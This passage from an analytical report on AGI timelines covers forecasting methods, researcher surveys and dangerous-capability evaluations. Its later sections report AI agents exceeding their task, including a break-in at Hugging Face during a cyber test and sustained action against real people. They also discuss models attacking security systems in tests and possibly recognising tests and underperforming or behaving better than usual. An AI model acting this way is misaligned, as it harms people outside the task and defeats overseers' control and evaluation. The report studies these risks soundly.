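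Larger training runs can show fairly directly whether scaling has continued. It has continued if the loss falls as the curves predict and benchmark scores keep rising, but not if developers run short of useful data or a much larger run brings little gain. Sarma and colleagues point out, however, that both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores do little to resolve the disagreement about whether scaling is sufficient for advanced AI.

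To test whether current designs suffice, Sarma and colleagues would look at models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Robust performance on unfamiliar problems, questions about cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps would favour those who think current designs suffice, while brittle performance despite the extra compute would favour the critics. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to tell real generalisation from sophisticated use of similar examples. Fast progress on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of generalisation only to the extent that developers had not trained their models on similar games.

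The answer also depends on what counts as a "current design". Sarma and colleagues describe the optimists as expecting AGI from scaled-up models combined with tools, retrieval of stored information, written reasoning and gradual improvements in architecture. This claim is much broader than the claim that pretraining alone will suffice, and the history of ARC-AGI-1 supports it better. It is also harder to refute, because optimists can count almost any successful addition as a gradual improvement.

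The critics' most important claim for timelines may be that current systems cannot invent the design that would replace them, which Sarma and colleagues present as a variant. Suppose people working alone would need ten years to find the missing idea. If AI made the search 1.7 times as fast, the wait would be about six years. If AI helped only with engineering and the search depended on rare conceptual leaps, the wait would stay close to ten. The new mathematical proofs are some evidence that AI could help with the search. But Kirgis and colleagues found that AI showed weak judgement, which suggests that people would still have to recognise which ideas were worth pursuing.

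A $10 billion training run was supposed to show whether current designs are good enough, but it may come too late to be useful. If the largest run cost about $1 billion in 2025 and costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, the first $10 billion run would come in late 2027 or 2028. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, an AI company could automate its research before then.

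## Base rates, surveys and forecasting panels

Forecasters can also estimate when AGI will arrive without examining current systems in detail. They can start from how long ambitious research usually takes, or ask many people for dates and combine the answers. Some of the people who gave such dates also forecast benchmark scores and company revenues for 2025 and 2026. Comparing those forecasts with the results shows whether knowing AI systems well makes people better at predicting them.

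### A forecast from years without success

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has built AGI, which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

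Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that might succeed. The simplest method, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. Sixty-four years of research had passed without AGI by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 would be 1/66, and the chance for the 16 years from 2021 through 2036 would be about 20%. Davidson rejects this figure because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten, and ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly.

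His own method lets the forecaster choose the starting chance. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then on his preferred settings:

chance of success in the next year = 1 / (N + n)

chance of success within the next m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

The second line comes from multiplying the yearly chances of failure, where most terms cancel, and subtracting the product from 1. With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, it gives 16/379, or about 4%.

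In 1956, the same formula would have given about a 5% chance of AGI within 16 years, so 64 years of failure have lowered the estimate by only a sixth. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance by 2036 much below 5% must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The starting chance matters far more, but Davidson calls all his arguments for it fairly weak. He looked at 11 major scientific and technological advances, which had taken a median of 75 years. He also judged that technologies with as much effect on work as AGI appear less than once a century, which suggests a yearly chance below 1 in 100. His preferred range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 gives a 1% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

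### Counting trials by compute

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and computing power than a year in 1960, so Davidson also counts trials in units other than years. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when he counts researchers' work, and to 15% when he counts the compute used for the largest systems.

To see why, consider a simplified example in which compute doubled 60 times between 1956 and 2020. If it then grew at the measured rate of 3.6 times a year, it would double about 30 more times by 2036. Those 16 years are a fifth of the period from 1956 to 2036 but contain a third of its doublings. A starting chance of 1 in 281 per doubling gives the same chance of success by 2020 as the version based on years. With that starting chance, the chance of success between 2020 and 2036 is 30/370, or about 8%. If compute instead grew only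 1.36 times a year, it would double about seven times and the chance would be 2%.

The forecaster therefore needs technical knowledge that the method was designed to do without, including how much compute developers have used, how fast it will grow, and whether it is a better measure of progress towards AGI than time. Davidson gave 30% weight to each of his three units and 10% to AGI being impossible, which gave an overall probability of AGI by 2036 of about 8%. Other settings he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18%.

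The method suits people who doubt that anyone can say how far away AGI is. It does not require a list of missing abilities or a guess at how much of the work is complete, and it always leaves some chance of a very long wait. It also ignores everything researchers can observe about the systems themselves, which Davidson lists as a weakness. By the end of 2026 the number of failures will have reached 70, and the version based on years will again give about 4% for the following 16 years, regardless of what developers built in between. Ignoring this evidence can also make the estimate too high. In 2021 the systems were plainly not about to become AGI, yet the formula gave 2022 almost the same chance as 2036.

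A reader quoted in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objects that a "first trial" for AGI isn't a clearly defined event and can't have a sensible probability. Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of independent attempts, as his model assumes. He compared it with models in which researchers must complete several steps one after another. Those models gave a much lower chance of success in the next trial at first, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of his, because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain must allow for the possibility that only one does. The comparison answers the objection about independence better than the one about the first trial's probability.

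The estimate is most useful as a starting point. A forecaster who starts at 8% and ends at 50% must think the evidence from AI systems is about 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. A forecaster who starts at 4% needs evidence about twice as strong. Progress since 2020 may not be such strong evidence, because much of it could also have happened if AGI were still 30 years away.

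### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at any of six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

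The table gives the year by which respondents collectively thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the sample sizes of the earlier surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
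| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait for the first milestone, high-level machine intelligence, fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. But the two columns in the latest round are 56 years apart, almost three times the change in the first column since 2016. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* suggests that some respondents took "automation" to mean that employers would actually replace workers, although AI Impacts had told them to consider only feasibility.

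AI Impacts asks some survey respondents for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of being reached, and others for the probability that it will be reached by a given year. It assigns the two questions at random, so any difference between the groups must come from the wording or from chance. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that answers have been sensitive to choices that seem unimportant, and advises readers to treat the dates as rough estimates.

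Earlier surveys by other researchers are another reason for caution, because researchers' views have not moved steadily in one direction. Convergence Analysis reports that about 550 experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a 50% date of 2040, close to the latest figure. A 2018 survey gave 2068 for AI that could do 99% of paid tasks, an easier milestone than "every task". Part of each change probably comes from who answered and how the question was worded.

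Critics often suspect that people worried about AI are more likely to take part in surveys about it. AI Impacts limits this bias by writing to every author it can reach, paying respondents and leaving risk out of the invitation. In its 2023 survey, 95% of those who answered a first question finished. The biases it did find may make the survey's dates slightly too late. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented too, because the companies now publish less at the venues where the survey finds its respondents. The answers also predate the progress of 2025 and 2026.

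In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey that asked researchers how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. Of the researchers, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", but the question did not cover when AGI would arrive.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. Of these, 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. At least 18% of the sample must therefore have thought both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or would arrive within five years. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it shows that researchers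 who doubt scaling do not necessarily expect AGI to arrive late.

### Panels and forecasting platforms

Surveys of this kind use a new sample each time. The Forecasting Research Institute instead questions the same people repeatedly in its LEAP panel and can later check their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public.

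In April and May 2026, the median superforecaster on the panel expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert expected it in 2050. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century and use the institute's demanding definition.

Metaculus, a website where anybody can submit forecasts, gives earlier dates. Its median for AGI was 2041 in February 2023 and 2031 a year later, according to Convergence Analysis. On 26 July 2026, it listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800. If the 2031 and October 2032 dates are for the same question, the forecast moved about a year later while AI test results improved rapidly. Forecasters choose which questions to answer, so people already interested in AI probably supply most of these forecasts.

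The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 allows a direct comparison between generalists and specialists. It asked participants for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe that AGI exists by three dates. Convergence Analysis gives the median answers:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |
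| Experts on existential risk in general | 10% | 48% | 90% |

The superforecasters gave less than half the experts' probability for 2050. Four years later, LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than its experts did, so generalists don't always expect AGI later than specialists. The people and definitions differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much anyone changed their mind.

### How recent forecasts turned out

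In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He included his own forecasts, including some he made as a member of the LEAP panel from August 2025. In the table, LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems, and revenue is annualised, meaning the current rate is scaled to a full year.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
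| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
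| Revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were too low, and most experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave even lower ones. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress.

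Forecasters did better on the economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread benchmark scores. Progress on a benchmark usually follows an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a model starts at 5% and its odds of success triple every six months, it will score 14% after six months and 93% after two and a half years. Someone who expects the same gain in percentage points every six months will predict only about 48%.

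Todd scored his own forecasts and chose which ones to include. He reports that the outcomes of three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave and two fell outside. Counting this way favours wide ranges. A common alternative for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. If mathematicians confirm OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, his score on that question will be 0.86. If they reject it and no other solution appears, it will be 0.005. One surprising event can dominate the average score on a short list of questions, so a fair ranking of forecasters needs many questions.

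The date of a review also affects which errors it finds. A forecast for December that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as the outcome passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. Underestimates will therefore make up a larger share of the errors found in October than in January. The FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts were too low regardless of the review date, because the best score on a test never falls. But the questions are closely related, since scores, time horizons and revenue all rise faster when models improve faster. A forecaster who misjudged the general pace would get most of them wrong together, so the results are strong evidence of a single error that affected several questions.

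AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering account of people close to the technology. Of the five prominent public predictions it had settled by 4 September 2026, it judged only one correct, which was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. It counted the other four as misses. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

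Five predictions are too few to establish a success rate, and the site chooses the most attention-grabbing ones, which tend to be extreme. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months has tended to happen in six to 18 months. The two assessments therefore conflict less than they appear to, although Hinton's prediction was wrong by much more than a year.

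### Why short-range accuracy may not carry over

To predict next year's benchmark score, a forecaster can extend a recent trend on a fixed test. To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster must also judge how much ability AGI requires and whether the tests miss something important, and nobody has had feedback on those judgements. Convergence Analysis quotes the Forecasting Research Institute's own caution that superforecasters "do not have a track record in forecasting questions over long time horizons". AI experts don't have one either.

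The groups' answers suggest that predicting near-term AI progress and predicting when AGI will arrive take different skills. According to Todd, LEAP's superforecasters underestimated near-term progress more than its experts did, yet expect AGI three years sooner. In a 2023 survey that Convergence Analysis cites, the median American adult expected AGI in 2025, but members of the public were among those who most underestimated benchmark scores. A forecaster therefore can't simply adopt the AGI date of the group with the best short-range record.

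The FrontierMath result is a good reason to expect AGI sooner than the LEAP experts did, but how much sooner depends on the arguments about what current systems lack. The experts' median date is 2050, 24 years away. If all of that wait depended on progress that benchmarks measure, and that progress were twice as fast as the experts assumed, the date would move to 2038. If half of the wait were for an ability that benchmarks don't measure, and that ability were improving no faster than expected, the date would move only to 2044.

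### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

People who work at AI companies expect much faster progress than outsiders do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published in October, found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

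Insiders have seen unreleased models and use the best tools every day, so part of this gap may reflect better information. But researchers who already expect AGI soon may also be more likely to join frontier companies. Suppose that half of all AI researchers expect AGI soon, and that they are five times as likely as the rest to join a frontier company. Then 83% of the company's researchers will expect AGI soon, even if none of them learns anything new there. Colleagues who share an expectation may also reinforce it in one another. Asking the same people before and after they joined would help separate these effects, but Sacher and colleagues compared insiders and outsiders at a single point in time.

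Commercial interest may also distort forecasts. Employees of AI companies often own shares that would gain value if investors expected rapid progress, and leaders use their forecasts to attract money and staff. In a 2026 study by Karger and colleagues, AI experts predicted larger gains in productivity and economic growth from AI than economists, superforecasters and the public did. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter, attributes part of the difference to "talking your own book", which means promoting what you profit from. The study included only 52 AI experts, 27 of them in industry, and their answers could also reflect what they know.

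On the questions Todd reviewed, though, the people with the least to gain made less accurate forecasts than those with the most. Superforecasters, who have no particular stake in AI, underestimated its progress more than the experts did. Academic researchers, who dominate the AI Impacts sample, expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Forecasters should therefore lengthen insiders' timelines rather than dismiss them. Todd's rule multiplies a leader's stated wait by between one and three, which would turn "AGI within two years" into two to six years. He derived the rule from claims about the following few months, so applying it to AGI assumes that leaders predict distant milestones as well as they predict their next products.

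## Tests of dangerous capabilities and the dates of particular risks

Surveys and panels mostly ask when AGI will arrive, but systems well short of AGI could cause serious harm, as Sarma and colleagues stress. Other dangers may come after AGI, because they also depend on scarce materials or laboratory skill.

A misuse of AI becomes a pressing risk only when a system has the necessary ability, someone who means harm has access to it, and defences are too weak to stop them. The date when a system first has the ability (the capability date) is therefore the earliest the risk can begin, though it may begin later or never. For example, a frontier model might become able to exploit a certain weakness in January, and a model anyone can download might match it in August. If defenders fix the weakness in June, most attackers never get to exploit it, but if the fix takes until December, they have four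 months to do so.

### Cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. It estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take experts, much as METR does for software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated the doubling time of this length at eight months in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were part of a faster trend or a single jump.

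These revisions change the dates a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's tasks. Reaching eight hours would take 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one. About seven months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time, so this comparison overstates the jump at the frontier. Even so, a forecaster who extended either trend would probably have been about a year late.

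AISI has only those six long tasks, and few human timings for them. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because without the limit the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. AISI can therefore learn little from these tasks about progress beyond Mythos Preview.

For harder tests, AISI builds ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the target. The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity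 simulation*.

| Range | Defences | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a newer version; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | No active defenders | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, but no human defenders | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

A 30% success rate would be poor for an employee but may be enough for an attacker, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. But failed attempts can set off alarms in a defended network, and The Last Ones has no penalty for triggering them.

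The Zero Energy result has similar limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. But AISI knew the test well and still underestimated the models, as most forecasters did with benchmark scores. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

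According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it is possible, even probable, that the newest models can break into some British organisations unaided.

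"AI cyber risk" has several dates, depending on how well the target is defended. By April 2026, models could take over a weakly defended simulated network. A model that came out in September could take over a hardened one. No published result yet gives a date for defeating a capable security team. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent real AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These cases confirm that misuse is under way, but they don't show how much the AI mattered, because "AI-assisted" can mean a great deal of help or very little.

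### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

AI companies turn such results into decisions by setting thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, and the company rates each kind of danger separately. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general instruction.

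In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5-Codex, a programming model, as High in biology but below High in cybersecurity. Its system card for a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, forecast that models would cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future." OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). It treated the same model as High in biology but below High in AI self-improvement, so even one company's assessment of one model places these dangers at different stages.

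On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then unreleased. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

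Only seven months separate OpenAI's High and Critical decisions, but it made them on different grounds. In February OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High and applied the rating as a precaution. The security company Irregular also tested the model, and its *Model Evaluation* calls the rating conservative. The model did well on bounded tasks but completed none of Irregular's long scenarios. In September OpenAI believed that Astra had reached Critical. If models actually reached High only in May, for example, the step to Critical took four months. It would therefore be a mistake to extrapolate from the seven-month gap to a further level, but the dates are still useful to anyone planning safeguards, because OpenAI's safeguards follow its decisions.

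### Biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, held in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use frontier models without their usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

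The trial found no benefit on its main outcome, but it could easily have missed one. The ratio of the two success rates had a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group made more partial progress, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis added afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

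*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations, casts doubt on the obvious explanation that hands-on skill was the barrier. In one task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them finished. Rodriguez and colleagues found that just 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate among those who had a chance was up to 41%, not 21%. Bad advice from the models explained part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

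AI already helped a great deal with work that needs only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A good plan is less useful to someone who can't carry it out, but *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore a weak defence.

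OpenAI continued to treat its models as High in biology after the trial. It also treated GPT-5 as High, and the trial's participants could use that model in the last two weeks. The null result and the rating can both be reasonable because they concern different things. Hong and colleagues estimated the average effect on beginners over eight weeks, and they warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. A company has to consider all possible users, including skilled ones, and decide whether to add safeguards before it knows how much a model would help them.

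The decision to add safeguards depends on the possible losses as well as the probabilities. If safeguards cost C, and going without them when they are necessary causes a loss of L, a company should add them whenever the probability that they are necessary exceeds C/L. If L is a hundred times C, the company should add them at any probability above 1%. A forecaster could therefore put the chance that a model gives dangerous help at 10%, agree with the High rating, and still expect the danger itself to be years away.

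That danger also depends on whether an attacker can obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it, as Steph Guerra points out in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), and each stage gives defenders a chance to intervene, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Britain is spending £100 million on a laboratory to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines faster, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. If such defences work, the biological risk could become pressing only after AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute defines to exclude physical work. The risk could become pressing before AGI if the defences fail and better models close the gap that the reanalysis found.

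Newer tests have not settled which is more likely. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes biology tests of GPT-6.2 that include exploratory ones and a simulated laboratory. Neither kind shows what a beginner could do in a real laboratory.

### Agents that acted without authorisation

Capability tests show what a model can do when instructed. Loss of control also depends on what the model does unprompted, and on whether its operators notice and can stop it. Several incidents in 2026 provided evidence on both.

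In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about it until a week later. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector.

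These incidents remove some of the doubt about whether test results carry over to real systems, since the systems were real and the operators had not asked for the actions. They also show that skilled organisations can fail to contain agents during tests meant to measure danger. They don't show how often agents go wrong, because nobody has published how many similar runs passed without trouble. Even a very low rate can produce incidents when companies run many agents. If each of 1,000 independent runs had a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one incident would be 63%.

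The incidents also do not amount to loss of control in the sense of a system that people can no longer stop. OpenAI deactivated one of the models involved, and AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs as they happened. In biology, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a weapons project by itself. For forecasts, the incidents are best treated as evidence that 2026 models can cause harm through unauthorised actions. The date of an uncontainable system remains as uncertain as before.

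### From the frontier to everybody else

Most attackers can't train a frontier model, so the timing of misuse risks depends on when they can get access to one. Developers of closed models can monitor users and refuse requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those protections largely disappear with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. RAND researchers found that removing the safeguards from several such models was cheap and easy.

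AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short cyber tasks and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on cyber ranges. AISI concludes that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

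Adding the lag to the date when a capability first appears gives a rough date for when open models will have it. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so an open model that could solve Zero Energy would follow between January and April 2027. Haigh expects one in 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The January to April estimate may be too early, because AISI measured the lag on models from before the jump to Mythos Preview and doesn't claim that open models will repeat that jump as fast.

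The evidence from July 2026 does not settle this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that the new Chinese model was well below the latest frontier models. Yet it beat GLM-5.2 and set a new record for open-weight models, The Decoder reports. When the frontier is moving fast, a model only months behind it can still be much less capable. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, closed models with a lead of five and a half months can do tasks about 2.3 times as long as open-weight models can. If it doubles every three months, the same lead lets them do tasks about 3.6 times as long.

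The lag also differs between fields. AISI's figure covers only cybersecurity, while RAND found the open models it tested quite comparable to frontier models in biology. In that field, the difficulty of the other steps in an attack protects the public more than the delay in access does.

Defenders can use the lag of four to seven months to prepare, provided that they get the closed models early and use them to find and fix flaws. But that is not long to replace old systems, and one company can't lengthen the lag alone by restricting its model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that sceptics cited this against Anthropic's warnings. The result shows how soon a rival can gain the same ability, though it does little to show that the ability was harmless.

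### Risk before release

Staff and automated agents inside a company use a new model before the public does, so the risk of unauthorised action there begins as soon as the model is capable enough and has access to the right tools. Fortune reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named, played a key role in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, which implies that its internal agents had weaker safeguards than its customers' agents.

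The company has since paused some frontier training for two weeks, and it now counts internal development among the settings where a misaligned model could do serious harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

A forecaster who dates risks by public releases will therefore date this kind of risk too late. Four weeks before the release of Astra began, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model, and the ability must have existed before the tests that revealed it. The same is true of the unreleased Anthropic models on METR's chart. Outsiders learn of such models only when a company or an evaluator chooses to tell them.

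### Tests that a model can recognise

All these dates depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, but a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. It might do worse than it could on a test of dangerous skills, which would make the capability seem to arrive later than it does, or behave better than usual on a test of obedience, which would make the model seem safer than it is.

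After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built tests that tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That could mean that Astra is much more reliable, that it more often recognised that it was being tested, or both. If a model would misbehave in 20% of real situations but recognised 90% of tests and behaved well in those, it would misbehave in only 2% of tests. Even if a model recognised none of the tests, a true attack rate of 3% would still be plausible after 100 independent tests without an attempt.

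Recognition is less of a worry when a model succeeds, because a model can't easily fake a break-in, though it can hide an ability. The Zero Energy result is therefore firm evidence of skill under those conditions, while GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence that it lacked the skill.

Precautionary thresholds push dates earlier. A company that acts at a 5% probability that a model has a dangerous capability may announce that the model has reached the threshold long before the year in which a forecaster's probability reaches 50%. Anyone who uses company ratings as data should therefore record whether the company found the capability or merely could not rule it out, and plot the two kinds of date separately.
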